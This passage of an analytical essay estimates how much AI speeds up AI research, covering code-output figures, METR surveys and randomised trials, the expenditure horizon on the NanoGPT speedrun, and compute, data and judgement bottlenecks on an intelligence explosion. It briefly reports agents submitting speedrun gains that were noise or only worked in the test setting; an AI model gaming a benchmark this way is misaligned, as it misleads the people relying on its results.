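The first is worth much more than the second, because a larger team has to coordinate and some of its members duplicate each other's work. The third tends to give the highest number, since people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The first is the most useful for judging the pace of research, but also the hardest to observe.

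### Counting code

The share of code that AI writes is easy to measure but is weak evidence of uplift. Claude's share at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. It would have risen just as much if engineers had dictated their code to Claude instead of typing it, and worked no faster.

The amount of code is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

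The two figures are hard to reconcile. If each engineer now produced eight times as much code and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer used to produce. Yet one employee told colleagues that he or she had not written any code for about five months. The mismatch arises partly because Anthropic's method of attributing code misses some of Claude's work, and because the remainder includes code generated by other software.

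Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that eight times as much code implies a researcher uplift of more than 2, in the first of the three senses above. He treats research output, Y, as a combination of code, q_n, and all other work, q_o:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at 50%, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. For M = 8, he gets a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

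The result depends heavily on that 50%. The uplift is 1.9 with β at 30% and 4.3 with β at 70%, and it exceeds 2 only if coding used to take more than a third of researchers' time. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary β.

The formula also assumes that extra code can make up moderately well for a shortage of other work. Changing this assumption has little effect on the uplift, which stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 when Kwa varied how well one can replace the other over a wide range. This is because researchers choose how to spend their time. If extra code were of little use, they would spend less time coding and gain a lot of time for other work, but AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If extra code were very useful, they would spend most of their day coding, so a fivefold gain in coding speed would be enough to produce that much.

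Kwa discusses several reasons why a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024:

- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 cuts the growth in code from 8 to 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.
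- People may write code that they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page that displays how the tasks in a project depend on each other.
- Researchers may write more code because it has become fun, in which case the way they spend their time no longer shows what is valuable.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, gives these problems more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real growth in code is closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Rush also doubts that the figure covers the right people, because Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the past year. Gains concentrated in jobs outside research would do little for AI progress.

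Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. His argument makes an uplift close to 1 hard to believe, because nobody would reorganise their work around a tool that saved so little time. It is much less certain that the uplift is above 2, since either a lower β or Rush's discount would bring the estimate below that. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers spend on coding and by checking how many of the new lines of code are useful.

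### Asking the people who use it

Surveys can cover work that leaves no trace in a codebase. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more useful work they produced with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

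The difference arises because AI changes which tasks people choose. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Measured by speed, the fixes count as four years of work, but Anthropic had long put off such clean-up, which suggests that it didn't consider the result worth four years of an engineer's time.

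AI can increase a researcher's speed much more than the value of her work. Suppose she spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week as before. In the other 10 hours, she uses AI to build charts and tools that would have taken 100 hours by hand but are only as useful to her as 20 hours of her normal work. Her speed has increased by a factor of 3.25 (130/40), while the value of her work has increased by a factor of 1.25 (50/40).

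METR treats even the value figures with caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Two of the three value questions should have produced roughly the same answer but didn't. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged such gains in the past. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains.

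Anthropic's best-known figure is also self-reported. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would without any AI. The poll asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra tasks. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

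Redwood Research objects that Anthropic never explained what the 4 was meant to measure. The essay's rough guess for Mythos Preview is 1.55, where the number means how many times faster everyone works at everything, and its author thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is one outsider's judgement, but Anthropic has published too little about the poll for anyone to refute it. METR (2026) made similar complaints about another staff survey in its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, which considered the survey too small and poorly framed to be much evidence about the level of risk.

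Self-reported uplift at Anthropic has kept rising. In November The Indian Express reported that users of the best internal model put their own uplift at about 12 on average. If people exaggerate by a similar factor each time, repeated polls can still show the direction of change. But the exaggeration could grow, because the longer people have gone without trying to do their job without AI, the harder it is to imagine doing so.

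### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids this problem by having people do some of their work without AI. METR ran the first such trial on experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

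That result is now out of date because it concerns tools from before most developers worked with coding agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
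| Late 2025 | 47 new participants | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

In the two later results, developers worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI as without it. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

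This habit can hide nearly all of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1, meaning no speedup.

Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken. METR has considered shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning developers rather than individual tasks to the group without AI. Each change would help, but the people who depend on AI most will still be the least willing to give it up for a month.

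The trial is the strongest design for measuring assisted work, and its most lasting result is probably the gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what happened. Subtracting the same 40 points from a 2026 poll would be a mistake, since the tools and users' experience with them have both changed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, weighs the trials against the fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll and estimates a coding uplift of about 2, with 1.04 as a rough lower bound. Others could reasonably get 1.5 or 3 from the same evidence.

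### What AI can do without people

AI companies have started to report how much research their models do with little help. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to a measure it calls the R&D Automation Index. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

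An AI's share of the work is hard to convert into an uplift. If people did as much as before and Claude's 26% was additional work of equal value, total output would be 1.35 times what it was (1/0.74). If Claude only took over work that people would have finished just as quickly, the uplift would be 1. If Claude's work freed the best researchers for more important problems, the uplift could be well above 1.35.

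OpenAI's announcement of an automated research intern in the same month has a similar weakness. The company based the claim on its own measurements, and the definition depends on the length of the tasks the system can do, not on how much faster OpenAI's research has become. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The system may still save a lot of time, but that depends on how long the help takes.

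A test with a fixed task and a score is easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold gain as a gain in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains a frontier model, so it can't be sped up by anything close to 52 times. The comparison with people also stops at eight hours, and Anthropic doesn't report what a person could do in a month.

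### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) published a measure intended to avoid both problems, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents usually find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck, while people keep making progress, so the agent is the better buy only when the budget is below the horizon.

METR applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR (2026) had explained in April that such contests are useful because a long public record of improvements gives a rough idea of how much human effort each one took. The starting code is also good enough that an agent can't score highly just by removing obvious waste.

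To estimate the cost of the human labor, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants about six of their improvements. These took about 142 hours in total and cut the training time by 9.8%, or around 14 hours for each 1%. Most of the time went into ideas that didn't work. METR also used a Claude model to estimate the effort behind every record, and adjusted the results upwards because its estimates for the six known cases were too low. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

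METR then let six models work on the March 2026 version of the code, with 32 chips and about $10,000 per run for model use and computing time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR reran their final code, the gains turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 came second with a gain of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

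Some of these gains would be useless outside the test. For example, one change froze part of the network just before training reached its target, which saved a little time but would easily fail in any other setting. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and half of the gain from GPT-5.5. The maintainer liked a few ideas, especially GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as tinkering with settings.

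The dollar figures depend strongly on the estimate of human cost.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest estimate of human cost, the agents are worth almost nothing and their order changes. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, because it left out the people whose papers inspired the contestants and the time spent discussing ideas. Correcting for this would make the agents look better than they do in the middle row. METR also counted the cost of computing time for the agents but not for the people, although the two contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on it across all of their records.

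A horizon of $3,300 also doesn't mean that the agent saves $3,300. Suppose an agent finds a 1.2% gain for the first $1,000 and needs another $2,300 to raise it to 1.32%. A person would also charge $3,300 for a 1.32% gain, so the horizon is $3,300, and a company that spends this much on the agent saves nothing. If the company stops at $1,000, it gets a gain that a person would charge $3,000 for, so it saves $2,000. Running the agent again wouldn't save another $2,000, because it would mostly find the same improvements.

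METR puts all the human work on the contest at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone have so far had very little effect on it. That is convincing for the six models tested. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were already out and weren't tested. GPT-5 had a horizon of zero and Opus 4.8, released less than a year later, had one of $3,300, so these results go out of date quickly. METR also tested agents only on their own, and a person who picks the promising ideas out of an agent's 650 variants might do much better than a person or an agent alone.

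### Research without a score

Unlike the speedrun, a lot of research has no number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test of agents on such research, similar to the one on unpublished conference papers in Salvaggio's essay. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering for two research questions, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

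This test comes closest to what a researcher does, and people who knew the problem well judged the answers. But two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail, and authors who have spent months on one approach may be hard to convince of another. Still, the results fit those from the speedrun, where agents could write and run experiments but rarely had ideas that the maintainer found useful elsewhere. The results are a good reason not to extrapolate from a 52-fold gain on training code to research as a whole.

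### From faster tasks to faster projects

When AI speeds up one kind of task, the whole project speeds up by less. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding eight times as fast. Coding then takes 6.25% of the project's original time and the other work still takes 50%, so the project takes 56.25% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

In general, if AI makes a share s of the work g times as fast,

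project speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. In the example, even instantaneous coding would only double the project's speed. Speeding up the other half by just 30%, on top of the eightfold gain in coding, would make the project 2.2 times as fast. Once AI has made coding fast, small gains in reading, planning and interpreting results therefore speed up the project more than further gains in coding.

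The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they can use cheap code in place of something else, for example by testing ten versions of an idea instead of thinking for a week about which one to test. Kwa's model describes this with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when code can replace other work more easily:

uplift = (β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β))^(1/(σ−1))

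If σ is 1, this reduces to g^β. In every row of the table, β is 50% and coding is eight times as fast. The table assumes people divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

| σ | Time spent on coding afterwards | Code written | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 26% | 4.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 50% | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 89% | 14 times | 4.5 times |

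The first row applies Amdahl's law. In the other rows, researchers get more out of the same coding tool because they shift work towards it. An eightfold gain in coding speed could therefore mean anywhere from 1.8 to 4.5 times as much research, so Kwa prefers to start from the amount of code people write.

If people shift towards coding because it is pleasant or because managers can count it, code output rises but research output may even fall. The formula can't represent this because it assumes everyone allocates their time well.

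### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Faster researchers still have to share the company's chips. Redwood Research assumes that the speed of research on algorithms is proportional to

(labour speed)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, researchers who work four times as fast improve algorithms about 2.1 times as fast. The essay then assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and that growth in training compute, which faster researchers don't change, accounts for the rest.

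| Researcher uplift | Speed-up of research on algorithms | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 1.8 (half the work sped up 8 times) | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| 2.8 (Kwa's simplest estimate) | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

These speed-ups compare the pace with AI help to the pace without it. An eightfold gain on half of the work makes AI progress a quarter faster. The exponents are one person's judgement. The essay also lists 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible exponents for labour, and with those values an uplift of 4 speeds up AI progress by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.1.

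Kwa uses the same exponents but leaves out the last column, and so concludes that an uplift of about 3.5 would take Anthropic to its twofold threshold. But the threshold applies to the overall pace of AI progress, which includes training compute, so the relevant figure is 5.3.

In April, Anthropic thought it was much further away. In its system card for Mythos Preview, it put the necessary uplift at roughly ten times the level it had observed, or about 40 if that level was 4. Redwood Research finds this very hard to believe. By its formula, an uplift of 40 would make AI progress 5.4 times as fast, and still 2.3 times as fast with the lower exponent of 0.3. Either Anthropic has a very different model of how research works, or it didn't take the 4 literally.

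### Why uplift is not yet acceleration

If the uplift rose to 4 and stayed there, progress would speed up once, to about 1.8 times its rate without AI. For AI to cause continuing acceleration, the uplift has to keep growing.

Respondents to METR's survey think their value uplift from AI is growing, though more slowly than before. The median respondent put it at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. If the same figures held for AI researchers, Redwood Research's formula would give speed-ups of AI progress of about 1.10, 1.31 and 1.44. The pace of progress would rise by 19% between March 2025 and March 2026, and by 10% over the following year. These figures are weak evidence because respondents estimated the 2025 value from memory and the 2027 value is a forecast.

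An uplift also shows up late in the measured pace of progress, because a model can only help build the models that come after it. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic argued that any contribution AI made to the faster progress up to that model came from earlier models, not the one under assessment. Redwood Research replies that this should make people more worried, because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, Mythos Preview could be expected to speed it up even more.

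Uplift can also rise without better models. The people in METR's survey had used coding agents for only seven months on average, and they may just have learned to use them well. Running more agents on more chips can raise a company's uplift too. To isolate the effect of a better model, a company would have to give the same people two successive models with the same compute, and compare the gain in research with the gain in capability.

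## Checking whether compute, data or human judgement limits the cycle

A better model speeds up research only if nothing else the research needs runs short. Thousands of capable AI systems doing research are of little use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas, or if a few people have to approve every result. Shortages like these lower the elasticities in the core feedback loop, so a cycle that accelerates at first can stall even while the models keep getting better.

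### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

Research needs both thought and experiments, and each can partly replace the other. A researcher who thinks for a week may avoid a dozen pointless experiments, but many ideas sound good and fail only when someone tries them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa used for code and other work, can also describe how easily research labour (L, human or AI) replaces experimental compute (X). If both have equal weight, research effort is

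R = (½ × X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when labour grows and experimental compute doesn't.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, but the cap can be very high. The research organisation Forethought, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calculates that with σ at 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A cap that high would reassure few people. It would also be hard to detect early, because the rows for 0.83 and 1 barely differ when labour has grown only tenfold.

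Whitfill and Wu work out how σ affects whether acceleration can sustain itself once AI can do everything human researchers do. They hold all compute fixed, so AI labour grows only when better algorithms let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. γ is the weight of compute in research, and φ and λ mean the same as in the Jones model.

| σ | Condition for acceleration | Left side if φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7, γ = 0.5 |
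|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 |

AI labour doesn't affect the condition in the top row, because compute eventually limits how much that labour can add. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because it would mean a human team of constant size could produce an explosion without any AI.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a 1% gain in efficiency lets a company run 1% more experiments and 1% more AI researchers, both inputs grow at the same rate, so research effort rises by 1% whatever σ is. The condition then becomes φ + λ > 1, even when σ is below 1.

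This reply is good if small experiments are informative enough, but much weaker if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best. The number of such tests a company can run is roughly its research compute divided by the compute for one frontier model. Better algorithms raise the effective amount of both equally, so they don't increase the number of tests.

### Opposite answers from the same data

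Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company tends to use more compute per employee, and the size of this shift shows how well compute replaces labour:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If σ is 2, for example, a company uses four times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to compute prices. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labor easy to substitute for each other.

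They then repeated the estimate with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, which adds training compute to the equation. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because the two versions use different prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the price of compute is the right measure, they were switching to an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that compute can substitute for researchers' labor. If the price of an experiment is the right measure, they were paying more for an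 input they couldn't replace.

Neither version is clearly right. Adding training compute to the equation completely changes the raw-compute version's estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if that version is correct. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers that estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to tell whether σ is above or below it. The version with near-frontier experiments has the more serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They therefore assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments had stayed constant, which they acknowledge could make the estimate badly wrong.

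Even perfect data from those years would describe companies whose labour came from people, so they might not help us predict what happens when a company's AI labour grows a thousandfold while its chips stay the same. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill write that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which makes the growth of time horizons proportional to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, it calculates that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates rely on a seven-month doubling time that recent models have outpaced, and the assumption about compute rules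 out a software-only acceleration. The paper is therefore better evidence of how much a compute limit would slow progress than of whether one exists.

A company approaching this limit would notice it before research stopped speeding up. Its agents would propose more experiments than its chips could run, and the queue would get longer with each better model. Extra labour would also add less to research effort. In the row with σ at 0.83, another 1% of labour initially adds 0.5%, but only 0.2% after labour has grown a thousandfold. Outsiders might see the company move money from staff and agents to chips for experiments.

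### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Training compute could also limit the cycle, even if experiments are plentiful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that the most important algorithms of the past decade save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, compared with 21.7 if the separate savings are multiplied.

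They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at several sizes. To reach a modest standard, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a higher one, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
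| Move from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |

The gains in the top two rows grow with training scale, and they make up 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. In very small training runs, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new discovery. Suppose a company trains larger models every year but keeps the same transformer design, which includes a component that always halves the compute it needs. Its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of a transformer without the component. The 63% growth would stop if the company stopped making its training runs larger.

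Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could do to the feedback loop. Normally they write capability as C = A × T, where T is training compute. If better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, it could instead be

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 20 adds nothing more. Capability then rises only if T does, reaching 400 when both are 20. A company with fixed training compute could automate all of its research and still reach this limit.

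They reply that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. A method that makes the most of a small run was of little use to a company that would have ten times the compute two years later. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for such methods, as academic labs with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

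The historical evidence also has to be extrapolated a long way. Epoch AI objects that the experiments used far less compute than a frontier model, so the trends have to hold over another five orders of magnitude of compute. It also notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, an improvement that scale-dependent algorithms don't explain well.

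Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate that, with fixed compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that gain would have come from the transformer. Davidson suspects that researchers have been picking the easiest discoveries at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't keep doing if hardware were fixed.

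Forethought adds that scale dependence could also make an acceleration more likely. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of algorithms useful, a company that automates its research with far more compute than companies have today may have far more to discover. Past progress would then be a poor basis for predicting either an acceleration or the lack of one. Freezing training compute would probably slow algorithmic progress considerably, but there is too little evidence to conclude that progress would stop.

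A company can test each new method at several model sizes. If nearly all the gain appears in the largest runs, the cycle needs growing compute. Outsiders can instead watch the supply of compute, since a data centre takes years to plan and build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

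### Better data or better use of data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* attributes much of the measured gain in efficiency to better training data. Its main example is Qwen3, an open model with nearly the same design and training set-up as the older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and questions that resemble the benchmarks.

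Millidge bases this on his experience in the field and admits he presents no detailed evidence. He suggests a test in which researchers train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a test much like this. They combined model designs and data sets published between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on each combination. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

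This supports Millidge, but only for small models. Patel and Han point out that a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too, so careful filtering may help it less. Much research on model design also aims to stop large training runs from failing, and that benefit doesn't show up as an efficiency gain in small runs. The models were scored on easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

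The opposing view is that new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that most algorithmic progress was "data-augmenting" in this sense. If so, research itself eases a shortage of data, whereas on Millidge's view progress slows when the supply of better data slows.

That supply is limited for web text. Most of the data sets Patel and Han compared were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much people can improve a fixed collection. Developers can also order new data. Millidge describes experts writing questions with worked answers, and programmers building exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for models to practise on. He sees the need for so much handmade material as a reason to expect slower progress towards general AI.

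Whether this work limits the cycle depends on how much of it AI can do. Experts' time is an outside input that a company has to keep buying, but AI may take over much of the work. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, says automated researchers could probably choose better pretraining data by trial and error. Improving data might then be one of the first tasks that AI speeds up.

If data were running short, new models would improve mainly in subjects where the developer had recently bought or produced material, and each further gain would take more expert hours. The developer would also have to train on the same text more often. Patel and Han report that training on heavily filtered text for dozens of passes works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

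### Research judgement

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between AI that does its current tasks more efficiently and AI that can do tasks that only people could do before. The difference matters because research tasks depend on one another.

Suppose a project consists of 100 equally large tasks, all essential. People have to do ten, and AI does the other 90 almost instantly. Making the AI cheaper doesn't increase output any further. But if a new model can take over five of the remaining ten, each project requires half as much human work, so the same staff can finish twice as many. To double output again, AI would have to take over half of the remaining human work.

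In the paper's model, a 1% higher level of technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If no task can replace another and AI does its own share almost for free, research effort rises by μ% as well, so the total elasticity is

E = φ + λ × μ

With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, progress accelerates by itself only if μ is above 0.71. The model assumes there is enough compute. Even then, if AI never learned to choose research directions, for example, μ would eventually fall to zero and progress would slow.

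Evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models released in 2025. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another, of four attempts at autonomous research, that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. An idea that reviewers like may still fail, so their ratings are weaker evidence of an AI's judgement than the results of its experiments would be.

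Running more copies of the same AI may not make up for poor judgement. In METR's test on the NanoGPT contest, agents made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending. Cheaper inference could let a company run more agents, which then find further improvements, but Cunningham and colleagues take METR's result as a sign that this feedback loop is weak at present. If extra agents only rediscover the same easy gains, the company needs better models or better human guidance.

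Before human judgement becomes the limit, the number of experiments should rise much faster than the number of improvements a company keeps. People would spend more of their time reviewing AI work, and finished results would wait longer for a decision. Anthropic has already reported this for code. A large backlog of unread research results would be more worrying than a backlog of code, because more automatic checking can't easily clear it.

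### Temporary growth spurts

A growth spurt can end because the part of training that AI improves stops mattering. For two necessary processes with efficiencies A1 and A2, Cunningham and colleagues write overall efficiency, A, as

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose AI improves only process 2, which uses 80 of the 100 units of compute at the start. Process 1 always uses 20, so overall efficiency can never rise more than fivefold. A 1% improvement in process 2 raises overall efficiency by s%, where s is the fraction of compute that process 2 currently uses. This fraction falls as process 2 improves.

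For overall efficiency to accelerate by itself, the following has to hold:

φ + k × s − (1 − s) > 1

Here k is the strength the core loop would have if AI could improve everything. The last term, 1 − s, is the rate at which process 2 loses importance. The table uses 0.5 for φ and 1.2 for k.

| Compute for process 2 | Total compute | Overall efficiency | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
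| 80 | 100 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 40 | 60 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | −0.06 |

Overall efficiency stops accelerating once it has risen by a factor of about 1.6, far below the fivefold ceiling. Someone who tracked only process 2 would miss this, because that process keeps improving at an accelerating rate until it needs about 14 units of compute. By then, overall efficiency has almost tripled and its growth has been slowing for a while. A company that reports accelerating gains on one part of training should also report what share of total compute that part still uses.

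A spurt can also end because the part being improved has little left to gain. Suppose a company's software uses 50% of what its chips can do, and each successor cycle removes half of the remaining waste. That share rises to 75%, then 87.5%, then about 94%, so the work done per chip rises by 50% in the first cycle, 17% in the second and 7% in the third. Even reaching 100% would only double the original work per chip. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they provide the same gain in less than eight months.

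A share of a budget also can't exceed 100%, so OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to coding agents can't happen again. The same limit applies to reinforcement learning. If it began at 1% of a fixed training budget and grew tenfold a year, it would use the whole budget after two years.

These ceilings are the easiest limits to predict, because a company can measure its hardware use and knows how it divides its compute. It is much harder to know how far an algorithm is from the best possible one.

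### Easily checked work and broad usefulness

Cunningham and colleagues expect that if only narrow capabilities accelerate, the fastest gains will come in work that a program can check, such as mathematics, games, AI research and much of software development. AI might then solve old mathematical puzzles and help discover new materials but make little progress at messier jobs.

The improvements could also be narrow. An AI that searches for ways to raise benchmark scores may become very good at finding them without discovering how to make a model learn quickly in an unfamiliar setting. But it might also happen to find such a method, and the acceleration could then broaden quite suddenly. The probability of this is hard to estimate because it depends on algorithms nobody has found yet.

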